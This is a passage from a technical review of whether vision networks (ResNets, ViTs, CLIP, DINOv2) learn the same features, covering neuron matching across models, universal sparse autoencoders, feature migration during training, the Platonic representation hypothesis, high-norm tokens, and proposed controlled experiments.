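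The researchers also used the matched units to edit images, for example to empty a glass of beer. They did not change the unit directly, because direct changes produced visible flaws in large generators. Instead, they searched for a different random input that made the unit less active, and the image produced from that input had no beer. This again shows only a correlation between the unit's activity and beer in the image, not that the unit causes the beer to appear.

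### More shared neurons in larger models, but a smaller share

Three of the four researchers behind *Rosetta Neurons* later studied how the number of matches changes with model size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families with image generators of similar size, using 50,000 generated images. The generators were diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, but the new study used versions that produce an image in one step. The models had from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Two neurons counted as a match only if each was the other's best match.

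The number of matched neurons R grew as a power of the average number of neurons x in the two models:

R = c · x^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Language models with up to 30 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. Because α is below 1, the number of matches grows more slowly than the models do:

| Exponent | Matched neurons in a model with ten times as many neurons | Matched share, compared with the smaller model |
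| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

If a model with 40,000 neurons had 1,000 matches, an exponent of 0.6 would predict about 4,000 matches among 400,000 neurons. The matched share would fall from 2.5 to 1 percent.

The curves fit the data closely, with R² around 0.99, but each rests on few points, with three model sizes for DINOv2 and five each for OpenCLIP and Pixio. The two largest generators also come from different families than the smaller ones, so size is not the only thing that changes along the curve. DINOv3 showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training pushes some internal activations to resemble those from earlier in training.

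Matched neurons were also more selective in larger models. The researchers showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. In larger models, the answer was yes for more of the matched neurons and fewer of the others. As a check, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to predict from these 20 images which of ten new images would activate the neuron. Its predictions were correct 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, although five of the new images were among the neuron's strongest and the other five came from the weaker half.

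Dravid and colleagues explain the link between matching and selectivity with a simple model. A neuron's activation is the sum of one main feature and a mixture of others, and s is the variance due to the main feature divided by the variance due to everything else. If two networks share the main feature but mix in other features independently, the correlation between their neurons is

r = 1 / √[(1 + 1/s_A)(1 + 1/s_B)]

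If s = 9 in both networks, r is 0.9, but if s = 1 in both, r is 0.5, and some other neuron could easily correlate better. So matching may miss a feature that both networks have if each network mixes it with different things.

To explain the exponent, the researchers assume that a feature's importance falls off as rank^−β and that a network has limited capacity to give features clean neurons of their own. If the most important features get the most capacity, the number of clean neurons is proportional to x^(1/β). An observed exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β = 1.67. However, the researchers did not measure the distribution of importance in real models, so the theory is a possible but unconfirmed explanation for the exponent.

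All the vision models in this study, including the generators, are transformers. The study therefore shows that ViTs with different training objectives share neurons, but it can't show whether a ViT shares fewer neurons with a convolutional network than with another ViT. The researchers also did not sort the matched vision neurons by what they detect, so the matches might include many curve detectors or none.

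### What the controls exclude

Even a large table of random correlations always contains some mutual best matches, so Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks with random weights. They found very few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with model size. The matches in trained networks therefore cannot come from the architecture alone, or from the larger pool of candidates in bigger models.

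Matching units across models is a stricter test than finding interpretable features with an SAE. An SAE can find such features even in an untrained network, but few units match between two untrained networks, because their random weights combine the image content in different ways.

In a second control, the researchers used trained models but shuffled the positions for one of them, so that they compared each activation with one from an unrelated part of the data. Each neuron's distribution of activations stayed the same, but only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The matches therefore depend on neurons responding to the same places in the same images, not on a general similarity such as being active equally often.

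Generated images were another possible source of error. The researchers tested this with OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which can both process real photographs. Generated images produced about 93 percent as many matches as photographs, and most of the matches were the same.

The controls with untrained networks and shuffled data make it hard to dismiss the matches as accidents of the method. But both test only whether neurons respond alike, so two trained neurons that respond alike for different reasons would pass them.

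### One dictionary for several models

Matching single units also misses features that are shared as directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows how this can happen in networks trained on artificial data, where the true underlying variables are known. Almost all of the networks' representations contained the variables as linear mixtures, but single neurons lined up with single variables only when the data were sparse and activations could not be negative. Two networks can thus represent the same variables without any matching neurons.

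A universal SAE avoids this problem by learning one set of concepts for several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model i its own encoder and its own dictionary D, but made them share the list of concept activations Z:

Z = TopK(W_i(A_i − b_i))

Â_j = Z D_j

At each training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes its activations A_i as Z, and uses Z to reconstruct the activations of every model, including the one it picked. It then adds up the reconstruction errors and updates the picked model's encoder and dictionary. Suppose only one concept is active, with a value of 2. If its direction is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 0.6, 0.8) in another, the reconstructions are (2, 0) and (0, 1.2, 1.6), so the models can share a concept even though they have different numbers of dimensions.

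Thasarathan and colleagues trained 6,144 concepts on the final layers of DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does. To measure sharing, they counted how often each concept was active in each model and computed the entropy of the three models' shares of that total, scaled so that equal shares give 1. More than 1,000 concepts scored 1. Another group scored around 0.6, close to the value for a concept that is active equally often in two models and never in the third (log 2/log 3 = 0.63).

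Entropy alone is weak evidence of a shared concept, because a concept active on 1,000 patches in each model would score 1 even if the patches were all different. So the researchers also measured how often a concept was active in all three models on the same patch. For the 100 or so most important concepts, 50 to 80 percent of activations were shared in this way. The averages were much lower, at 34 percent for SigLIP, 33 percent for the supervised ViT and 27 percent for DINOv2. This means that when a concept is active on a patch in one model, it is usually inactive on that patch in at least one of the others.

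They also report that concepts active more often in all three models at once contributed more to the reconstruction. The correlation was 0.63, or 0.89 among concepts with at least 1,000 joint activations. They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of this correlation probably arises because a concept that is active on many patches has a higher average activation, which raises its importance score, and more chances to be active in all three models at once.

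One of the shared concepts is "curves", a well-known feature of InceptionV1. The researchers optimized an image to activate this concept in each of the three models, and all three images showed curves, though DINOv2 responded more strongly to large ones. This is further evidence that ViTs with different training represent curves, but it concerns a single concept in the final layer. The researchers did not test whether the concept responds to particular orientations or look for a family of such concepts.

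Other concepts were active mainly in one model. Some of those in SigLIP responded to both the visual and the textual elements of the same subject. They are closer to multimodal neurons than most results for ViTs, though they lie near the model's output. Those active mainly in DINOv2 included converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects.

Joint training favours shared concepts, because a concept that helps reconstruct the activations of all three models reduces the error more than a concept that helps with a single model. To compare the joint dictionary with ordinary ones, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each model. They found counterparts with a cosine similarity above 0.5 for 38 percent of the concepts in the supervised ViT, 26 percent in DINOv2 and 23 percent in SigLIP. Random directions gave none. The researchers suggest that joint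 training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But many of the counterparts could be missing because SAEs learn different concepts from one training run to the next.

Here too, all three models are transformers. The method doesn't require transformers, since each model has its own encoder and dictionary. Adding InceptionV1 and an early layer of each ViT would show whether the curves concept extends to a convolutional network.

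### Following a feature through training

The same techniques can match a network with earlier versions of itself. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer ViT on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and looked for each SAE feature in other layers and at other points in training.

Järve and colleagues used two tests. The first applies the original SAE to the other layer or epoch and checks whether the feature is active for the same images. This fails if the network still has the feature but represents it in a different direction. The second trains a new SAE on that layer or epoch and takes the feature whose activations best match the original's. This fails if the new SAE doesn't learn the feature. They kept the higher of the two scores.

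Both tests use Spearman correlation, which compares how two features rank the images and ignores the size of the activations. If a feature has activations of 1, 2 and 10 for three images, and its candidate has 3, 4 and 5, the rankings are identical and the score is 1, while the ordinary correlation would be 0.91. Taking the best match out of 960 features, and then the better of two tests, makes it easier to find a counterpart by chance. The researchers also note that ties are a problem, because a sparse feature has an activation of zero for most images.

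When features moved, it was mostly to earlier layers and early in training. In the most affected layers and epochs, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Movement to deeper layers was rare, affecting at most 4 percent of features at any starting point. The deeper layers settled first. These results come from one training run per dataset. They cover only the class token, so we can probably infer little from them about curve features, which researchers have found in the patch tokens.

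Depth is a poor guide to whether two features are the same. If a feature can move by two layers within one network, researchers shouldn't reject a match between two networks just because one unit is somewhat deeper than the other. Searching every layer, as the Rosetta method does, is safer than comparing only layers at the same relative depth.

### Similar responses with different causes

Ordinary photographs make different features look alike because some things nearly always occur together. Suppose a unit in one model detects curves, and a unit in another detects black rubber. Out of 100 patches, 12 contain a curve and 12 contain rubber, and 10 of these contain both because they show car tyres. If each unit has an activation of 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, their correlation is

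(0.10 − 0.12 × 0.12) / (0.12 × 0.88) = 0.81

The two units could easily be each other's best match by correlation, even though a drawn curve on a blank background would distinguish them. Adding more photographs of the same kind would not solve this problem. Olah and colleagues raised this objection to correlation in 2020, before any of the large matching studies.

Two units that detect the same thing may still compute it differently. Let x and y be two earlier features, each either absent (0) or fully present (1). A convolutional neuron could add them, subtract 1 and set negative results to zero. An attention head could multiply them by using x as its attention weight and y as the value it passes on. Both give 1 when the two features are present and 0 otherwise, so their correlation is exactly 1. They differ only when both features are partly present. With x = y = 0.5, for example, the neuron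 gives 0 and the head gives 0.25.

Features that move during training may be a real example of a network responding to the same images as before but with different weights. If a feature first appears after layer 5 early in training and after layer 3 later on, layers 4 and 5 can no longer be computing it.

Measures that compare whole populations of units have a similar weakness. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared populations whose responses vary continuously from unit to unit with populations whose units fall into separate clusters. Correlation-based measures gave high scores in both cases and did not distinguish them. The same happened with the units of a ViT.

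Matching could still be a good first step towards comparing circuits. After finding a matched pair of units in a ResNet and a ViT, researchers could test both on drawn images that distinguish between the features they might detect. They could then switch off earlier units one at a time to find the ten that most affect each member of the pair, and count how many of the ten in one model match one of the ten in the other. Pairs of unmatched units from the same layers would give a baseline. If matched pairs shared six of their ten inputs and unmatched pairs shared one, the two networks probably build the feature from similar parts, though they might arrange those parts differently in space.

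## Separating the effects of architecture, images and training objective

Finding the same feature in a ResNet and a ViT doesn't show why both have it. A shared curve detector, for example, may come from the photographs or from the training objective, because outlines help to tell objects apart. It may also come from a design feature that both architectures share, such as using the same weights across the whole image.

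If only one of the networks seems to have a feature, the cause may be a difference in architecture or training, or researchers may have examined neurons in one network and SAE features in the other.

### Comparisons that change one factor

Separating these explanations requires changing one factor at a time. The table sorts the existing evidence by architecture and training. A cell is empty if no study seems to have looked for any of the four findings in that combination.

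| Training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs with category labels | InceptionV1: curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors, specialized branches | Supervised ViT: curve features and one curve circuit |
| Scene photographs with labels (Places) | Curve detectors, candidate high-low frequency detectors | Empty |
| Images with captions | CLIP ResNets: multimodal neurons | CLIP ViTs: one curve circuit, specialized heads, neurons with abstract themes |
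| Photographs without labels | DINO ResNet-50: only units matched by the Rosetta method | DINOv2: one curve circuit, concepts for boundaries and blur |
| Images other than photographs | Empty | Empty |
| None (random weights) | Empty | Empty |

Models in the same row differ in architecture. CLIP's row offers the cleanest comparison because its ResNets and ViTs were trained on the same captioned images, but nobody has run the same test on both. Models in the same column often differ in both training images and objective, as CLIP's ViT and the supervised ViT do.

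The empty cells matter because factors can interact. Suppose researchers train ten networks of each kind and count how many develop a certain feature:

| | Photographs | Drawings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 10 |
| ViT | 10 | 1 |

The effect of architecture can depend on the training images. For example, a convolutional network might easily learn a feature from photographs or from another kind of image, while a ViT learns it only from photographs. Someone who trained both networks only on photographs would conclude that architecture makes no difference, and someone who tested only ViTs would conclude that the feature depends on photographs. Raghu and colleagues observed an interaction of this sort. Their largest ViTs developed local attention heads in the early layers after training on 300 million images, but not after training on ImageNet alone.

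### Strong and weak universality

The number of networks needed in each cell depends on which form of universality is being tested. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, networks draw on a common set of solutions, but which ones a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

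They tested this on small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to identify the single one that has the same effect. Addition on a clock is a simpler example of a group. A network can turn each number into a rotation, combine the two rotations, and give each possible answer c the score

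2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Here n is the number of hours on the clock, and k is a frequency that sets how far each hour rotates. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. With k = 1, the correct answer gets a score of 2, and the wrong answer, 3, gets a score of 1.73. With k = 5, their scores are 2 and −1.73. Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but adding the scores from both gives 4 and 0, so a network that does this separates the two answers more clearly.

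Chughtai and colleagues found versions of this algorithm in both MLPs and transformers, across seven groups and four random starts for each. But the networks used different frequencies, or different equivalents of frequencies in other groups. In 50 MLPs trained on the 120 rearrangements, two of the six possible solutions were the most common, and one never appeared. Transformers consistently learned fewer of the solutions than MLPs, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

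These networks were tiny, and the complete list of solutions is known from mathematics, whereas nobody has such a list for photographs. But if image networks also learn different selections from a shared set of features, a single ViT without high-low frequency detectors is weak evidence about ViTs in general. If such detectors form in half of all training runs, five runs would all lack them only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), so each combination of architecture, images and training objective needs several runs. The CLIP ResNets already look more like the weak form of universality, since all of them had a neuron for Donald Trump but only some had one for the United Kingdom.

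Two networks could also differ in every feature but arrange their features in the same way. For example, two vision networks might have curve features at different orientations but arrange them in the same ring. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested for shared arrangements in language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired SAE features whose activations correlated, then checked whether features that lie close together in one model have partners that lie close together in the other. The arrangements matched much better than they did for random pairs, although the researchers first removed pairs that had lowered the scores, such as those for punctuation and line breaks.

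### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks with different architectures, objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three reasons: few solutions work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

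Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with a variety of architectures, objectives and training sets. For each image, they found the k images that one model represents most similarly and calculated the fraction that were also among the k nearest in a second model. If 3 of 10 neighbours are the same, the score is 0.3. The models that performed well on more tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. They also cite a 2015 experiment that joined part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on Places, with a learned linear step in between. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

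Two networks can place images in similar neighbourhoods without having similar neurons. Suppose two neurons in one network respond to three images with activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two neurons in another respond with (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). The second set is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so the distances between images are the same, but the individual neurons respond quite differently. Networks could therefore converge in Huh and colleagues' sense without sharing any curve neurons.

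How much the models' representations converge is also disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the models, even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling one model's inputs, so that its representation of each image or caption was no longer paired with the other model's, and finding the threshold t that only about 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed. A score s above this threshold becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), so a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

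Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common measure that compares all the images at once, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they compared neighbourhoods instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

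*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbourhood measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper tested all four combinations of local or global, with or without exact distances. Its global measure without exact distances finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts the links the models share. Models converged on which items are linked, both locally and globally, but much less on the exact distances.

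Even the neighbourhoods overlap only modestly between vision and language models. Huh and colleagues reported a maximum overlap of 0.16 and left open whether that is high. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, as in Gröger and colleagues' tests, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01 for a single pair of layers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation instead of a shared representation of reality.

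None of these corrections separates the effects of convolution from those of attention. Gröger and colleagues took the class token from every vision model, so their vision models were all transformers. Mahner, Lam and Pereira come closer to a factorial comparison in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They reduced the similarities between objects in 162 vision models to a small set of dimensions, then estimated how often each dimension reappeared across models. Differences in architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions were universal.

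This makes it less likely that the shared dimensions come from one architecture. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the training images. If most of the models learned from ordinary photographs, the images may have varied too little to show an effect. The dimensions also describe which objects a model treats as similar, so models could share them without sharing curve detectors.

### What the design of a ViT adds

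Some features do seem to come from the architecture, often from an identifiable part of it. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes position detectors, which respond to particular rows, columns or patches and together cover the whole patch grid. The areas they respond to are more diffuse in deeper layers, probably because attention mixes information from different positions.

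Position detectors come from the position embeddings. Without the embeddings, an attention layer would compute the same outputs for a shuffled set of patches, but in a different order, so no feature could respond to the third row of patches in every image. On a 14 by 14 grid, 14 row features and 14 column features are enough to identify all 196 locations. A convolutional network has no position embeddings, although the padding around the image can give it some information about where the image's edges are.

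The study also traced a circuit for L3#509, a feature that is active on the left side of objects. Two narrow position detectors in layer 0 contribute to a broader one in layer 1, which in turn contributes to L3#509. Relying on position is a little odd, because the left side of an object can be anywhere in an image. The ViT may be using a shortcut, since photographers tend to put objects near the centre, where their left sides fall in the left half of the picture. Moving an object to the right edge of the image would test this. If L3#509 depends on the shortcut, its activation should fall.

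The detector for L-shaped corners, L0#5, fails when a corner crosses a patch boundary, because no token then receives the whole corner. An L that fits in a 6 by 6 pixel square lies within one patch in 11 × 11 = 121 of the 256 possible alignments, or 47 percent. An L that needs 12 by 12 pixels does so in 5 × 5 = 25 alignments, or 10 percent. This limitation comes from the non-overlapping patches, not from attention, so a convolutional network with the same non-overlapping first layer should have it too.

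High-norm tokens are harder to explain. These are a few tokens in some ViTs whose vectors are far longer than the rest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them mainly in background patches with little information. They concluded that the ViT reuses these tokens for internal computation. When they added a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

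Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these tests on more models. They trained simple classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model:

| Task | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the token's position | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Classifying the whole image | 50.0% | 68.3% |

The high-norm tokens had evidently lost information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. This account fits other models less well. Darcet and colleagues had linked the tokens to large models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small ones, and found none in DINO or the smaller DINOv2 models. In a small OpenCLIP model, high-norm tokens predicted position slightly better than ordinary ones (8.2 against 6.8 percent). The tokens had still other roles in Swin and PVT,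 two ViT designs that process the image at several resolutions.

Attention makes this use of background patches possible because it lets every token get information from any other. In a convolutional network, a position affects only its neighbours in the next layer, so a patch of sky would be a poor place to store information about the whole image. But attention alone can't be the cause, since DINO has attention and no high-norm tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the high-norm tokens to particular neurons and removed these tokens by changing the neurons' activations. It remains unclear why training produces such neurons in some ViTs and not in others. Language models have similar tokens, which suggests that the phenomenon depends more on the transformer architecture than on image data.

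| Finding | Likely source | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position detectors | Position embeddings | Train a ViT without them |
| Corner detector tied to one patch | Non-overlapping patches | Use overlapping patches |
| High-norm tokens | Attention combined with some kinds of training | Train the same ViT with different objectives and the same images |

### Edges from natural images alone

For simple edges, there is good evidence that the images are responsible. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural images from a few basic patterns. This is called sparse coding. If I is the patch, φ_i are the patterns and a_i are their activations, a simple version minimizes

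Σ (I − Σ a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ |a_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second penalizes activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a patch contains a line of 16 pixels, each with a brightness of 1.25. A pattern with the value 0.25 at those pixels rebuilds the line with a single activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Sixteen patterns of one pixel each would need 16 activations of 1.25, at a penalty of 20λ. Lines and edges are common in natural images, so having patterns for them lowers the total penalty. Olshausen and Field's model learned small, oriented patterns, similar to the stimuli that many cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly.

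The model had no convolution, attention or category labels. Edge detectors therefore seem to require only natural images and some pressure to keep few units active. This doesn't settle the cause of the four findings, because all of them are more complex than an edge.

Sparse coding also complicates the search in ViTs, because training an SAE is almost the same task. Both minimize reconstruction error while limiting the number of active features. The patch embedding is a linear function of the pixels, so training an SAE on the earliest layers is close to sparse coding the photographs themselves. The SAE could find lines, and perhaps tight curves, that depend little on what the ViT has learned. To check this, researchers could train an SAE directly on 16 by 16 pixel patches. Curve features in the ViT's second layer would be better evidence that the ViT computes them if they had no counterpart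 in this SAE.

### What agreement with animals adds

Mice have cells that resemble high-low frequency detectors, although animals do not learn to see from ImageNet labels or by the procedure that trains these networks. Mahner and colleagues also found that models with more universal dimensions better predicted human similarity judgments and activity in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects.

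However, processing in the early visual cortex of animals resembles convolution more than attention, because cells there respond to small areas of the visual field and cells with similar preferences occur across the field. A feature shared by InceptionV1 and a mouse could therefore still depend on local processing. Finding the feature in a ViT would be stronger evidence that it does not.

Animals also see objects with outlines and textures and have to recognize some of them, so agreement between brains and networks doesn't show whether the images or the task is responsible. Huh and colleagues mention both as possible causes.

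### The problem of similar photographs

Nearly all the image models in these comparisons learned from photographs people took and posted online. Such photographs often contain blurred backgrounds, which make high-low frequency detectors useful, and signs and labels, which CLIP learned to read. The models may share features because they learned from similar photographs.

Some evidence suggests that shared training data makes models more alike. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied how much training data models shared, while keeping the architecture, task and amount of data the same. More overlap generally led to more similar representations. So did more overlap between tasks, and the trend was strongest when both increased together. Measured similarity also depends on the test images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational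 similarity across datasets* (2024) found that similarities between self-supervised models, which learn without labels, carried over from one test set to another better than those between classifiers or image-text models.

The objection limits the claim of universality, but a catalogue of features that form in any network trained on photographs would still be useful, because most vision models learn from photographs. Shared data also do not guarantee shared features, since Chughtai and colleagues' networks differed even when they had the same architecture and training data.

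Testing the stronger claim, that these features would form regardless of the training images, requires networks trained on other kinds of images. The models trained on Places don't qualify, because Places also consists of photographs. Abstract patterns differ from photographs in so many ways that if a feature were missing, it would be hard to explain why. It would be more informative to remove from the photographs only the property that might produce the feature.

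To separate these effects for curve detectors, researchers could generate two sets of computer-drawn scenes with the same objects, layouts and colours. One set would have curved outlines, and the other would have a few straight segments in place of each curve. Training every combination of two architectures, two sets of scenes and two objectives from five random starts would take 40 runs, which is feasible for small networks. They would then test all 40 networks, along with untrained copies, on the same drawn curves, lines and corners.

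| Curve detectors form in | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| Both architectures, but only with curved scenes | The images are responsible |
| Both architectures with both sets, but not in untrained copies | Training on edges of any kind is enough |
| Only convolutional networks, with both sets | Convolution is responsible |
| Convolutional networks with both sets, ViTs only with curved scenes | Convolution can replace experience with curves |
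| Only networks trained with labels | The objective is responsible |
| Untrained copies as well | The search method or the test images are responsible |

The same approach would work for the other features. For high-low frequency detectors, one set of scenes would have blurred backgrounds and the other would be in focus throughout, with textures of similar fineness on every surface. For multimodal neurons, researchers could blur all the writing in the images of a captioned training set and retrain both of CLIP's encoders. Neurons that respond to photographs and drawings of spiders might still form, but they should no longer respond to the printed word "spider".
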